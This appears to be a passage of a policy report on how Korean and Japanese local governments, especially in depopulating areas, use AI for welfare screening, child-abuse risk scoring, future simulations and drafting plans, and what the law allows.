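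The ministry keeps adding data and collecting it more often. In June 2026 it moved to collecting records such as electricity and water every month instead of every two months (신, 2026, *복지부, 위기정보 입수주기 2개월→매월로 단축*). In July, 신 reported that the next additions are likely to include victims of illegal lenders, debtors whose repayment plans have failed and households with unusual water use (신, 2026, *복지부, 위기가구 발굴 확대…'불법사금융 피해자·취약채무자' 구제*).

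A round of checks in October 2026 covered about 190,000 people. At the end of that month, the welfare ministry also opened a fast route for the financial regulator to refer victims of illegal lending to their municipality, according to 신 (2026), in *복지부, 19만명 대상 복지사각지대 발굴…사금융 피해자 '긴급의뢰 체계' 가동*. Such a referral needs little prediction, since the victim has presumably already reported the problem.

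A separate system screens for children at risk. Every three months it combines 44 types of record, including missed vaccinations, missed health checks and long absences from school. A township officer then visits the families it selects.

### How many people get help?

The ministry says that 880,000 people whom the system had flagged received help in 2025. That is about 13.5 times the number in 2016, the system's first full year, when about 65,000 people received help. This is a fairer measure of growth than the ministry's figure of 44 times, which compares 2025 with the 20,000 people helped in 2015, when the system ran for only one month.

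The share of flagged people who receive help has also risen. The agency that runs the system puts the rise at 43.8 percentage points over ten years, according to 이데일리's *AI로 복지서비스 지원율 3배 높였다…한국사회보장정보원 공공혁신 수상* (2026), which calls it a threefold increase. These figures imply a rise from about 22% to about 66%.

The cumulative totals are worse. The system has flagged 9.45 million people since 2015, and fewer than half were connected to any public or private service, according to 서울신문's *위기신호 945만명 찾고도…긴급복지 손길은 고작 1.4%* (2026). Only 1.4%, or about 130,000 people, received emergency welfare, the state's short-term aid for sudden crises. These totals are compatible with the agency's figures, because the early years pull down the average and because "help" can mean anything from a monthly benefit to a food parcel from a charity. 서울신문 reports heavy reliance on private support.

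None of these figures measures how accurate the model is. A flagged person may receive no help because nothing was wrong, which is a false alarm, but also because they earned slightly too much to qualify, refused help or had moved away. The share of flagged people who receive help could rise because the model improved, because more services became available or because offices began recording smaller kinds of help. The share also leaves out households in crisis that the model did not flag. To estimate how many there are, officers would have to visit a random sample of unflagged households, and an understaffed office has little time for that.

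The national figures do not separate out depopulating counties, but one rural figure comes from Gokseong, a south-western county with fewer than 30,000 residents. In the winter of 2019–20, its officials assessed 502 people in about twelve weeks and provided services to 107 of them, or 21%, according to Kim, in *Gokseong-gun Actively Works to Eliminate Welfare Blind Spots*. The county may have found some of the 502 through the national list and others through local contacts, so the 21% shows how often winter visits in a rural county lead to help, not the model's success rate.

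### Deaths after the system began

The Songpa family, whose case led the government to build the system, had reportedly never fallen behind on its rent or utility bills. A system that relies heavily on arrears might have missed the family.

In later cases the records did contain warnings. In August 2022 police found a mother and two daughters dead in Suwon, a city of more than a million people south of Seoul. They had been seriously ill and had not paid their health insurance premiums for 16 months. Officials had gone to the family's registered address in neighbouring Hwaseong, but they were not living there. Three months later police found a mother and daughter dead in Sinchon, in western Seoul. They too were months behind on their bills and had moved without registering their new address.

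More data would not have helped much in either case, because the officials needed a current address. Officials still had this problem in June 2026, when the ministry planned visits to 3,000 people from crisis households whose whereabouts could not be confirmed, according to 이데일리's *복지부, 폭염·호우 취약계층 보호 총력…소재 불명 위기가구 3000명 전수조사* (2026).

All these deaths happened in or near Seoul. A rural county probably has less trouble with addresses, since someone in the village usually knows who lives where. It may have more trouble with people who leave few traces in the data. An old farmer who owns his house, uses little electricity and has a son in Busan who pays the bills can go hungry without ever falling behind on them.

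### A worked example

Suppose a county has 10,000 households, 100 of them in crisis. A screening tool that catches 80% of these flags 80 and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900, which adds 990 false alarms. Of the 1,070 households flagged, about one in thirteen is in crisis.

Two officers who each visit 20 households a week need about 27 weeks to finish the list. If they visit in no particular order, a household in crisis waits about three months on average. If a new list arrives every two months, three more will arrive before they finish the first.

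The tool is still worth having, because officers find one household in crisis per 13 visits with the list and would find one per hundred if they picked households at random. A good ranking would help further by putting the worst cases near the top. But the tool doesn't let officers make more visits each week. Once they find a household in crisis, somebody also has to fill in the application, look for a service with a free place and go back to see whether it helped, and the 27 weeks don't include that work.

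A better model or more staff would shorten the wait. Halving the false alarm rate to 5% would cut the list to 575 names and the visits to about 14 weeks. Hiring a third officer while keeping the original tool would cut the visits to about 18 weeks and give the county someone to do the follow-up. Faster data lengthens the wait in an office that is already behind, because monthly records can add new names before anyone has looked at the old ones.

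Korea's 1.4% figure suggests that eligibility rules are a further limit. Even a well-staffed office can't give emergency welfare to people who don't qualify, however well the software finds them.

### Letting a machine make the first call

Automated telephone calls can shorten the list of people whom local officers need to see. Since 2024 the Korean ministry has used these calls to make first contact with people its system has flagged. The calls include questions about health, money and other difficulties, and the local officer receives the answers and decides whom to follow up in person.

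Suppose that in the worked example the calls correctly clear 70% of the 990 false alarms, but also wrongly clear 10% of the 80 households in crisis because some people are too ashamed or confused to say that anything is wrong. The officers then have 369 visits to make, which takes about nine weeks, and the county misses 28 households in crisis instead of 20. Whether this is better than visiting everyone on the original list depends on what would happen to families during the extra 18 weeks those visits would take. Both rates are invented, and an office could measure its own only by visiting some of the people the calls had cleared. People who owe money to illegal lenders may also have good reasons not to answer calls from unknown numbers.

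Bucheon, a city of more than 700,000 people between Seoul and Incheon, uses automated calls to tell vulnerable residents about services they could apply for. Applications were on average 29.7% higher than in the same period a year earlier. The calls also included a check of memory and thinking, and the city referred the 371 people found to be at high risk of mild cognitive impairment to dementia centres. The rise in applications is encouraging, but there was no control group, so other publicity or a change in the benefits could explain part of it. The 371 people need a proper examination, and some will turn out to be well. Bucheon is also densely built, and its dementia centres are close to the people it refers.

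Check-in calls go to people the office already knows about. The software regularly rings an older person who lives alone and alerts an official if nobody answers or if the answers suggest trouble. The ministry planned to check on 566,000 older people living alone in the winter of 2026–27, but the announcement does not include how many of the checks would be automated.

Rural counties have the strongest reasons to want such calls. Lee and Eom found that care for older people is already the most common subject of the AI projects they plan. But while an officer in a city like Bucheon can walk to the flat of someone who has not picked up, the same check in a mountain county may take an hour's drive, and most unanswered calls will have harmless causes, such as poor hearing or a morning in the fields.

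In *소멸위험지역 노인돌봄체계의 현황과 과제*, a study of care for older people in Korea's most depopulated areas, 김세진 and 정찬우 (2026) consider remote monitoring very suitable there because home visits take so long. They note, however, that the national emergency-alarm service covers disabled people and older people who live alone, but not frail couples, who are common in sparsely populated areas. They also expect internet connections to be poor and want neighbours to help people use the equipment. In a survey they cite, 26.4% of care agencies in rural townships had difficulty finding workers, so a county may have nobody to send even when a monitoring call correctly establishes that someone needs help.

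### Mie Prefecture's 39%

In Japan, the power to remove a child from home lies mostly with prefectures and large cities, and town officials who are worried about a child refer the case to them. Their child guidance centres can take a child into temporary custody, normally for up to two months.

Mie, in central Japan, began work on a risk assessment after two babies died of abuse in 2012. *三重県におけるAIを活用した児童虐待支援システムの導入について*, by 三重県児童相談センター, sets out the principles the prefecture adopted first. Staff were to put the child's safety above good relations with the parents. They were also to accept that some children would be taken into custody unnecessarily, because leaving a child at home for lack of certainty could be fatal. From 2014 they used a checklist with 15 grounds for considering custody.

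Researchers then used about 6,000 of the prefecture's cases to build a tablet application, and all the prefecture's child guidance centres adopted it in July 2020 (岸本 and 工藤, 2025, *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく*). The application finds past cases with similar answers on the risk sheet and shows the percentage in which staff took the child into custody.

This percentage describes what staff did in the past, not the probability that a parent is abusing the child or that the child will die. Past decisions also depended on more than danger. Mie's two custody shelters had 35 places in total, and 岸本 and 工藤 note that centres in Japan often can't take in a high-risk child because the shelter is full. If staff in Mie left children at home for that reason, the percentages for later children with similar answers would be lower.

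On 8 February 2022 a nursery in Tsu, the prefectural capital, reported that a small girl had bruises on both cheeks and both ears. Staff from the centre visited the home, talked to the mother at the door and decided against custody. They ticked "no" on the risk sheet for points nobody had checked. The application produced its figure of 39% the next day.

The girl stopped attending nursery in July 2022. In December the nursery asked the centre to act, and the centre checked that her older sister was going to school. In late January 2023 a nursery worker went to the house and saw the girl playing, but the centre did not visit. She died on 26 May 2023, aged four, and police arrested her mother the next month on suspicion of injury resulting in death.

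The prefecture's review committee found that staff had made almost no use of the AI in deciding to leave the girl at home, and that login records showed no sign that the caseworker or a supervisor had looked at its result that day (*三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書*, 三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会, 2024). This contradicted early news reports, which gave the impression that officials had left her there because of the AI's low score. The committee added that results normally took until the next day because of the way the system was run. AiCAN, which supplies the application, replied that its software displays them immediately.

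So the case is poor evidence that the AI misled anyone, and poor evidence about the tool's accuracy. The 39% score was not clearly wrong, since the head of the centre later described it as in line with an expert's sense of the case at the time. The more serious problem was that the score became out of date. Staff did not meet the family again or enter any new information, so it stayed at 39% for more than a year while the girl's absence increased the danger.

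Much simpler tools might have done more. The prefecture's list of grounds for considering custody includes bruises above the neck and losing contact with a child during follow-up. If the list had not changed since 2014, both applied to this girl. The review committee also found that she had gained almost no weight in about a year at the nursery, which a growth chart would have shown. An automatic alert for a long absence or stalled weight gain needs no machine learning, although someone would still have to visit the home.

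The prefecture responded by telling staff to check the AI's risk assessment. It's hard to say whether that would have helped in 2022, since a figure of 39% could as easily have reassured them as alarmed them. Tsu, with about 270,000 residents, is slowly shrinking, but it is a regional capital with specialist staff nearby. Staff from the centre would take longer to reach a remote town.

### The national tool

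Starting in 2021, the Japanese government spent about a billion yen on a tool that every child guidance centre could use. Its developers trained it on about 5,000 records of abuse cases. Staff would answer 91 questions about injuries, the parents and the home, and the tool would score the need for custody and the risk of further abuse, each from 0 to 100.

The Nomura Research Institute tested the AI scoring tool in the autumn of 2024 and reported the results in *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (野村総合研究所, 2025). Child guidance centres in ten local governments supplied 100 past cases, chosen to cover a range of abuse types, home circumstances and custody decisions. Staff acted out the emergency meeting at which they would normally decide, and entered only what they had known at the time. Senior staff then judged whether each score fitted their own view of the case.

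| Senior staff's view of the score | Need for custody | Further abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to use | 8 | 3 |
| Unable to judge | 1 | 5 |

Staff judged 37 of the 100 custody scores sound and had doubts about the other 63. Press reports put the number of doubtful scores at 62, apparently because they left out the case that staff could not judge. Most of the errors were dangerous ones, because the scores were too low for the child's situation. The tool did best in cases where staff least needed its help. More than half of the sound scores were high ones that picked up signs such as serious injuries or a child's refusal to go home.

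The main cause was the form, where most answers recorded whether something was present and not how bad it was, so a graze and a set of old and new bruises could count the same. The form also had no place to record that a child feared a parent, or that a grandmother could take the child in. Nomura Research Institute concluded that more training data or a better algorithm would not fix this, because the model never received the necessary information. Adding questions would make the form too slow to fill in during an emergency.

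The institute had set three conditions for national release. The scores had to be reasonably accurate, no high-risk case could get a low score, and the tool had to be practical in an urgent meeting. The tool roughly met the third condition and failed the other two. The Children and Families Agency, which is responsible for child protection, postponed the release. The results were in its December 2024 papers but became national news only in March 2025. The agency turned to software that transcribes and summarises interviews, and hopes later tools can learn from written case notes.

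The 63% is a rate of disagreement with senior staff. Nobody knows what would have happened to each child under a different decision, so the test could not establish how often the staff were wrong. The staff knew what their centre had decided, which may have influenced their view of the score. The researchers wanted a varied set of cases, so the rate in everyday use could be higher or lower.

Human staff do not meet the second condition either, as the death in Tsu shows. The government still had reason to require it of the tool, because a national tool repeats the same flaw in every centre, while the mistakes of individual caseworkers vary. Inexperienced staff would also be the most likely to rely on the tool and the least able to spot its errors. In April 2023 nearly half of Japan's child welfare caseworkers had less than three years' experience, and staff in the test worried that a low score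 would give newcomers a false first impression. The government was probably right to postpone the tool, given that 41 scores were too low.

Eight of the ten centres in the test were in urban areas. Hiroshima Prefecture offers a better example of screening in depopulating places. Four municipalities there combine health, welfare and school records to give each child a risk level, and two of them, Fuchū City and Miyoshi, are shrinking inland cities of under 60,000 people. When a child's level passes a threshold, municipal staff review the reasons for the prediction and the details of the case. They then register the child with the local child protection network, and the people who know the family discuss whether it needs support, according to *子供の予防的支援構築事業における実証期間の成果と課題について* (広島県). A false alarm takes some staff time and perhaps leads to an unwelcome inquiry, which is much less serious than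 a mistaken custody decision. The municipalities began offering support on this basis in 2023 and 2024.

### Is screening worth its costs?

The best argument for screening is that welfare based on applications misses people who are too ill, ashamed or badly informed to apply. 이주미 (2026), in *탈신청주의를 위한 데이터 측면에서의 검토 사항*, describes two ways in which linked records could help. The state could keep the application and use its own data to spare people most of the form. Or it could watch for changes in the data and work out for itself that a payment is due. She would start with benefits such as child allowance that need little or no means test, and simplify public assistance before automating any of it, because official records can't fully capture a sudden crisis or money from relatives. (Legal limits on automated benefit decisions are a further obstacle.)

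About 12 million people in Korea have already joined a scheme that tells them which benefits they may qualify for. In the first half of 2026 the ministry began to send regular notices based on members' latest income and assets, according to 이데일리's *"몰라서 못 받는 복지 없게"…복지멤버십 정기안내 첫 시행* (2026). Comparing someone's income with a threshold is much easier than predicting a crisis, and a mistake usually leads only to an unnecessary message. But people must join to receive the notices, and the most isolated are the least likely to join.

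Every screening tool misses people, and officials may come to treat anyone who is not on the list as safe. In the worked example, the list omits 20 of the 100 households in crisis, but without the tool the office might have found hardly any of the 100. The outcome depends on whether the office keeps its other sources of information. If the two officers spend all 27 weeks on the list, they have no time to respond when a nurse or shopkeeper rings about a household the software missed.

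Privacy is a harder problem, because the people concerned have not asked for help. Korea's list draws on debts and medical bills, and may soon include water use. Another Korean system, for people at risk of dying alone, adds unusual patterns of electricity use and diagnoses such as alcohol-related disease. In a township of two thousand people, the officer who reads these records may have gone to school with the person they describe. Supporters answer that the state already holds most of this information and would be using it to help the person. That defence is reasonable if officials can use the data only to offer help, but it fails if they can later use the same records to cut a benefit or collect a debt. People who suspect this may avoid the officer who visits them. Showing officers only the general reason for a visit would reduce the intrusion but make the visit harder to prepare for.

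Small places also have local knowledge that the software lacks. 김세진 and 정찬우 describe villages where neighbours have known each other for decades and look after one another, and they want care services to build on this. A county that replaces visits with calls and lists would gradually lose officials who know these neighbours. But neighbours may overlook a newcomer or a family they dislike, and villagers may keep quiet about violence in a respected household. Local knowledge also helps only if someone acts on it. In Tsu, nursery staff noticed the girl's bruises, reported them and later asked the centre to visit, and they had her weight on file. The software could not have added much to what the nursery staff already knew.

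## Can AI draw up a town's plans?

A municipal plan affects every resident, unlike welfare screening, which affects one household at a time. In a depopulating locality, much of the planning involves choosing what to give up. Plans help decide which schools stay open, which bridges the town repairs, whether a clinic keeps its subsidy and which outlying settlements still have a bus.

The comprehensive plan is a town's highest-level plan and usually runs for about ten years. In Kure, a shrinking port in Hiroshima Prefecture, it has three tiers: a vision of the city in ten years' time, a basic plan setting out five years of measures, and a list of projects. Kure City described these tiers to an assembly committee in June 2025 in *第５次呉市長期総合計画 後期基本計画の策定について*. Plans for particular fields must be consistent with the comprehensive plan. On the island of Tsushima, the ten-year plan also contains the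 strategy against population decline, according to Tsushima City's *第3次対馬市総合計画 概要版*.

The mayor usually still needs the assembly to act before a town's plan can be carried out. The assembly must amend an ordinance before a school can close, and approve the money that keeps a clinic open. But by then officials have usually studied and costed only the options in the plan. AI can influence those options by simulating the town's future, taking part in residents' discussions or drafting the plan.

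### Twenty thousand futures

The best-known simulation comes from Kyoto University and the engineering company Hitachi. *AIの活用により、持続可能な日本の未来に向けた政策を提言* (2017) uses it to recommend policies for Japan up to 2052. Experts at the university named 149 factors that matter for the country's future, from the birth rate and tax revenue to happiness and morality, and drew 333 causal links between them.

Each link has a strength and a delay. A later model for Nagano Prefecture includes a link from anxiety about the future to births, with a strength of 0.44 and a delay of 60 months. If anxiety rises by 10%, births fall by 4.4% five years later. Through further links, the number of children falls by about 0.25% and the total population by about 0.03%. Each number also has a margin of uncertainty, which for this delay is another 60 months, so births could respond at any point from immediately to ten years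 later.

The computer picks values at random within these margins, runs the model forward to 2052 and repeats this about 20,000 times. It then sorts the results into 23 groups of similar futures. To find the point where two groups split, it works backwards from the end, adding small disturbances and checking whether a run can still switch from one group to the other. It then changes each factor slightly at that point. A factor matters if changing it raises the share of runs that lead to a given future from, for example, 50% to 60%.

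Most of this is rule-based AI, since people write the links and the software applies them. Only the grouping of results resembles machine learning.

*AI-based Public Policy Studies and the Vision of Localization Society* (Hiroi and Fukuda, 2021) lists the main division first among its findings, between futures in which people concentrate in big cities and futures in which they spread out across the regions. The two groups diverged 8 to 10 years after the study, between about 2025 and 2027, and did not converge again. A second split followed after 17 to 20 years, when some of the dispersed futures ran into severe fiscal or environmental trouble.

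The experts preferred dispersal, and the software had no part in that choice. A 2021 presentation by Hitachi's Koji Fukuda, *政策提言AIの仕組みと活用*, shows how they scored each group of futures on eight subjects. The best dispersed futures did well on population, regional life, inequality and happiness, and moderately well on the rest. The concentrated futures did well on public finances, the environment and jobs, and poorly on the other five. Someone who cared mainly about public debt could choose concentration from the same scores.

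### How far to trust the turning point

If the model is right, Japan has almost no time left to choose. The Tokyo area still gains people from the rest of the country, which would put Japan on the concentrated path. But the date of the turning point depends on the delays in the model, which the experts set by hand before adjusting the model against past statistics. Errors of a few years in several of these delays could move that date by years.

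Some of the factors are also odd. Morality had the second-largest influence in favour of dispersal, though no official statistic measures it. The largest influence in favour of concentration was concentration itself, which is nearly circular.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers revised the causal links and ran the simulation again to look at Japan after COVID. In *AIの活用により、ポストコロナの望ましい未来に向けた政策を提言* (2021), Kyoto University and Hitachi Consulting now preferred a future in which cities and regions coexist. The turning points for reaching a dispersed society were 2024 and 2028. Kyoto University and Hitachi (2025) have since applied the method to the whole world, using 294 indicators.

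By contrast, Mori and Murakami (2025), using a different model in *Sustainability of cities under declining population and decreasing distance frictions*, expect fewer and larger cities and more rural depopulation, and favour investing in key centres. These results also depend on assumptions. Mori, in *The future of cities and regions under population decline*, projects Japan's cities to the year 2200 by extending fifty years of movement towards large cities, so the projection partly assumes that concentration will continue.

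The disagreement matters less to a single village than it might seem, because a hamlet at the end of a valley could lose its bus under either national future. A country can spread its people across the regions while each region gathers them into a few towns. Nagano, a mountainous prefecture, expects its population to fall to 1.59 million by 2050, about 30% below its peak. After about 150 meetings with 3,000 people, it called in *信州未来共創戦略* for a shift from dispersed to clustered living.

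### Nagano's two models

Nagano was the first local government to try the simulation, which it ran twice. For the first run, officials and company staff took many of their keywords from the prefecture's existing five-year plan, according to *AIを活用した、長野県の持続可能な未来に向けた政策研究について* (2019), by Nagano Prefecture and its partners. The simulation identified tourism, regional branding and public transport among the influential factors. Because the model was built largely from the plan's vocabulary, it was unlikely to point to a policy that the plan had missed.

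The second attempt, which Nagano Prefecture and Hitachi Consulting reported in *AIを活用した長野県の未来に関するシミュレーション* (2022), was meant to be more objective.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 283 | 215 |
| Indicators with no statistics behind them | 140 | 0 |
| Causal links | 676 | 529 |
| Strength of links | Mostly set by hand | Regression on 22 years of data, or reasoning from data |
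| Groups of futures | 6 | 7 |
| Preferred future splits off | From 2028–29 | From 2029 |
| Strongest factors at that point | Local tax revenue, fertility rate, births | University places, energy use, forest stock |

The two versions, produced three years apart for the same prefecture, give nearly the same dates but different advice. One focuses on births and tax revenue, the other on university places and energy. The second model is easier to check because every indicator has a number. But a regression on two series of 22 yearly values can find a link where there is none. If bus use falls while the number of solar panels rises, the two will look connected even if neither affects the other.

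The second model also kept changes in the child, working-age and elderly populations within 30% of the official projections. This made the results more realistic but ruled out any in which population decline was largely avoided.

People also interpreted the results, rating the seven groups in twelve fields and choosing the one that improved in seven fields and worsened in none. The prefecture gave the results to its planning council as background. The plan that followed, summarised in Nagano Prefecture's *しあわせ信州創造プラン 3.0 のポイント* (2023), has eight flagship projects and lists compulsory rooftop solar panels as something to consider. The projects include making the prefecture attractive to women and young people, cutting carbon emissions and improving local transport. All three subjects also appeared in the simulation's advice for the years before 2029, but this is weak evidence of influence,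 since a Japanese prefecture would probably have chosen them anyway.

A single outside event can also make a simulation wrong. Nagano's first study included a separate model of the Ina Valley. The model added new indicators and links from 2027, when a magnetic-levitation railway was due to open there. The railway company has since abandoned that date.

### Smaller users

Takahama, a city of just under 50,000 in industrial Aichi Prefecture, used the simulation more cautiously. It is not depopulating, but its results show the sort of choice a town faces. Hitachi Consulting described the case in *政策提言AIの事例紹介* (2021). The simulation produced six groups of futures, which the city narrowed to three based on happiness and birth rates. In one, both rose but more people moved away than moved in. In another, the birth rate rose sharply but public finances and attachment to the area suffered. In the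 third, local pride grew but disaster preparedness and public finances worsened. The city agreed to consult its departments and residents before choosing.

Maniwa, a depopulating mountain city in Okayama Prefecture, used the tool in 2018. Iki, a depopulating island city in Nagasaki Prefecture, used it more recently. Iki had 24,948 residents in 2020, according to the prefecture's island development plan. When Hitachi launched a full municipal service in May 2026, it announced that Iki had used the simulation to check and revise the direction of its policies. Checking an existing policy is more modest than choosing a future from scratch, and probably more sensible for a small office.

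The service includes a good deal of human help. Hitachi runs workshops in which municipal staff choose indicators, build the model and interpret the results (Hitachi, 2026). Partner firms with experience of writing municipal plans then help staff put measures into the plan and win agreement inside the office. The technology has been used more than 20 times, in some cases by private organisations in energy and manufacturing.

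The best argument for the simulation is that its assumptions are written down. Fukuda hopes that people who disagree about policy will compare their models of society and find where they differ. A resident of Iki who doubts that tourism brings young families back could object to that link. The island's dialogue meetings are a suitable setting for this, and Iki City's *壱岐活き対話型社会「壱岐(粋)なSociety5.0」* reports a total attendance of 321 at three of them. But few people will read 500 links, and most will see only a chart with one future marked as the best.

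Forecasts like these also need checking against actual outcomes. In 2021 Hitachi Consulting proposed a regional policy centre whose work would include comparing simulations with what later happened. Until someone publishes such comparisons for several places, the simulations are better used to organise discussion than to predict what will happen.

### The workshop in Higashikagura

Generative AI can join that discussion directly. In August 2024 the think tank NIRA and the town of Higashikagura, in central Hokkaido, held two experimental sessions on what the town should be like in 2050 (谷口 and 竹中, 2025). Ten residents took part: seven junior high school pupils, one high school pupil, one university student and one working adult. Half discussed education and half the town's development. Higashikagura has about 10,000 people and has been growing because it is next to the city of Asahikawa, but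 the town expects its population to shrink later.

At the first session, a moderator put the participants' questions to ChatGPT and projected the answers. Most participants talked about everyday problems: infrequent buses, unpleasant bus stops, teachers who struggled with digital devices, and hardly any flowers in a town that called itself a "town of flowers".

Twelve days later, each participant had a computer, and student advisers helped them question ChatGPT. One participant asked about buses in 2050, and the answer mentioned community buses that bring residents together. The participant then proposed turning bus stops into comfortable places where people could meet while they waited. Another participant belonged to a dance and theatre group that the town largely ignored. ChatGPT's answer about the performing arts connected local culture with local identity, which led to a proposal for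 songs and plays about Higashikagura.

谷口 and 竹中 credit ChatGPT with helping participants move from complaints to proposals. It may well have helped, and one participant who was quiet in the group asked it many questions. But the second session was designed to produce proposals, and the participants also had more experience, time to think and an adviser beside them. A comparison group with advisers but no ChatGPT would have shown how much the software added.

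The organisers also edited the participants' ideas. They tried to keep as many as possible, but considered whether each was the town's responsibility and whether it fitted existing policy. A representative handed the finished vision to the committee preparing the town's twelve-year comprehensive plan.

The most useful finding came from a small test in which 谷口 and 竹中 asked ChatGPT to play a resident and give an opinion on tourism. ChatGPT emphasised the recovery in visitor numbers when they supplied only the mayor's annual policy speech, and said the town should do more when they supplied only a survey of residents. When they supplied both documents, it mentioned both points. Whoever chooses the documents can therefore change the simulated resident's opinion without changing the question.

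谷口 and 竹中 also warn about invented facts, political bias, people's distrust of AI and the difficulty of explaining how it reached an answer. ChatGPT got the share of older residents wrong in an analysis for a handout, so the organisers and town staff checked the facts before using the analysis. ChatGPT also tends to miss what people know from living in a place. It praised Higashikagura's flowers because similar praise appears on so many web pages.

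Their nine safeguards begin with keeping people in charge of the discussion and being clear about why AI is there. Organisers should balance the documents they supply, keep personal information out, label AI output and test likely questions beforehand. They should also publish as much as they can about how they used AI, have an expert check the process and train their own staff. Higashikagura had two outside AI specialists and four student advisers for ten participants. A town that can't hire an engineer would struggle to repeat this without help.

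### Drafting plans and assembly answers

Drafting is already far more common than simulation or AI-assisted workshops. In the survey by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), reports of local governments using generative AI to draft plans rose from 117 in 2023 to 385 in 2024 and 731 in 2025. Reports of using it to draft answers to assembly questions rose from 145 to 602 and then 1,085, and to draft by-laws from 33 to 167 and then 416. Part of the increase comes from more offices having the software, but reports of plan drafting per responding office also rose from 0.43 to 0.59 in the latest year.

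These figures don't show whether AI wrote a whole chapter or tidied a paragraph. They also don't separate comprehensive plans from those the office writes because the state requires them, such as a food waste plan, where it hardly matters who wrote the draft if nobody reads it. The survey doesn't report results for depopulating localities separately.

Assembly answers are more consequential, because even a promise to "consider" a new bus route can commit the office to months of work. Members usually submit questions in advance, officials draft replies, and the mayor or a senior official delivers them. Hyūga, the shrinking city of 58,000 that reported less late-night overtime, used AI on up to 96% of more than 150 questions. That figure includes preparing supporting material as well as drafting replies, so the share of answers AI drafted may be lower.

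Hyūga's system draws on the city's past answers, which helps officials avoid contradicting something the mayor said two years ago but may also make repeating an old position easier than reconsidering it. AI-drafted plans could have the same problem, because assembly minutes and existing plans are among the materials that local governments most often give their AI when they customise it.

There is less evidence from South Korea. Lee and Eom found five clusters of AI projects in municipal innovation plans, and none includes drawing up population or land-use plans. A depopulating county could still be using a chatbot to draft such a plan, since officials probably wouldn't list that as an innovation project.

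### Does the first draft set the agenda?

Suppose a town has three half-empty primary schools, and the draft plan compares keeping all three with merging them into one. Residents argue about those two options for a year, and nobody works out what it would cost to keep two. The town could still choose to keep two, but leaving that option out of the draft has made it much less likely.

Reviewers often leave the structure of a draft alone. In Hirado, a shrinking city in Nagasaki Prefecture, a committee of residents and experts reviewed part of the comprehensive plan. The first changes listed in the city's comparison table are mostly to wording. One removes "though few" from a sentence about young people taking up farming. The committee may have agreed with the draft, so this is only weak evidence of how much drafters can decide.

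The drafter's power also depends on what happens if the assembly rejects the proposal. Suppose a clinic gets 10 million yen a year and will keep getting that if the proposal fails. The assembly would like to give it 40 million, and the mayor wants 80 million. If the assembly can only accept or reject, the mayor can propose nearly 70 million and it will accept, because that is still closer to 40 million than 10 million is. If the assembly can amend the figure, it will cut it to 40 million, and the mayor gains nothing from writing the proposal.

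Japanese assemblies can amend budgets and ordinances as well as reject them, which limits the mayor's advantage. But they can cut spending more freely than they can increase it, and a Korean council needs the consent of the mayor or county head to increase an item or add a new one. A draft budget that leaves out funding for a clinic is therefore harder to correct than one that includes too much.

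An AI's draft reflects the documents and instructions that officials give it and whatever was common in its training data, not an interest of its own, such as saving a clinic. The claim about first drafts is therefore partly right, but most of the power belongs to the people who set up the task and the mayor who submits the result. AI gains practical control only if they stop checking what it left out.

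Consultants already write many small towns' plans, and AI could either add to their work or reduce it. For Hyōgo Prefecture's simulation, Hitachi Consulting advised on the indicators and drafted both the causal model and an interpretation of the results. Officials helped revise the model, for instance by removing false correlations, but the simulation still gave the consultants more to do. Ordinary generative AI could have the opposite effect, because a clerk who knows the area can now produce a long draft without hiring a firm in Tokyo. The clerk would then have to do the explaining that a consultant can do at meetings, such as why the plan ignores one of the town's schools.

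With AI, an assembly member with no staff can also draft a rival plan in an afternoon, which was hardly possible when only the mayor had people to write one. The member will still need the office's figures on repair costs and pupil numbers, so publishing those figures would help the assembly more than giving it the same software. The assembly could also repeat the Higashikagura test by having the software draft the chapter on schools twice, once from the mayor's speech and once from the residents' survey, and asking officials to explain the differences.

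## Does the law let a machine decide?

A town's plans take effect only after the mayor, and usually the assembly, has acted on them. In an individual case, though, software could read an application, apply the rules and send the answer without any official seeing the file. South Korea has allowed this since 2021, but only where a statute provides for it and the law leaves no discretion. Japan has no general statute on the subject, but its internal affairs ministry believes an office can already leave much of the judgement to AI, because the decision still legally belongs to the mayor.

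Most of these rules apply equally to a mountain village and a big city, but the village has far fewer people to carry them out.

### What Japanese offices were doing in 2025

In late 2024 the ministry set up a study group of academics on how AI fits Japan's laws on administrative procedure, appeals and freedom of information. The group's interim review, *行政通則法的観点からのAI利活用調査研究会 中間整理* (2025), includes a survey of national and local bodies that already used AI to support or replace human judgement, or had rules for doing so. None of them had used AI directly to make dispositions or considered doing so.

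Since the group had approached the keenest users, AI dispositions were probably rare or absent elsewhere too. But the result depends on what counts as using AI directly. The ministry's summary of the review lists selecting children for nursery places as an example of AI in a supporting role. In Saitama, software works out which child gets which place, and the city sends the letters. A lawyer can call this support because the city adopts the result as its own, though the software has largely settled where each child goes. The review has no breakdown by municipality size, so it can't show whether depopulating localities differ.

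The bodies in the survey saw no legal problems with their use of AI. The study group thought this was because they had not been told where the limits were and so had cautiously kept to uses that were unlikely to cause trouble. Some wanted to know what records to keep. The group also worried that officials could come to rely on useful software so much that it in effect replaced their judgement, without anyone intending it. It recommended a guideline before any new statute, because the ministry can revise a guideline quickly as the technology changes.

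Courts abroad have disagreed about when software that supports a decision counts as making it. *デジタル技術を活用した行政に関する法的課題の調査研究 報告書* (行政管理研究センター, 2024), a report commissioned by the ministry, contrasts an American case with European ones. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a court to use a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, because a person made the final decision. European judges treated a credit score as an automated decision, because the lender's answer depended so heavily on it. An official's signature may be enough to make a decision human under the American approach, while under the European approach it also matters how much the official relied on the software.

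### Two ways to sort the work

In May 2026 the ministry presented its proposals for the guideline in *行政通則法AI利活用ガイドライン（仮称）の方向性について* (2026). They sort work by how much judgement it needs and by how close it comes to an official statement to the public. The ministry's own examples fill all four combinations:

| | Internal | Close to an official statement |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Arranging a meeting | Summarising research for a new policy |
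| High judgement | Taking the minutes of a difficult policy debate | Drafting a new policy and the material announcing it |

If an office used AI to arrange a meeting, staff would not need to check each output, but the office would need accurate data and a way to trace what the system did. If it used AI to draft a new policy, a person would have to examine the output before adopting it, check the facts and monitor the system regularly.

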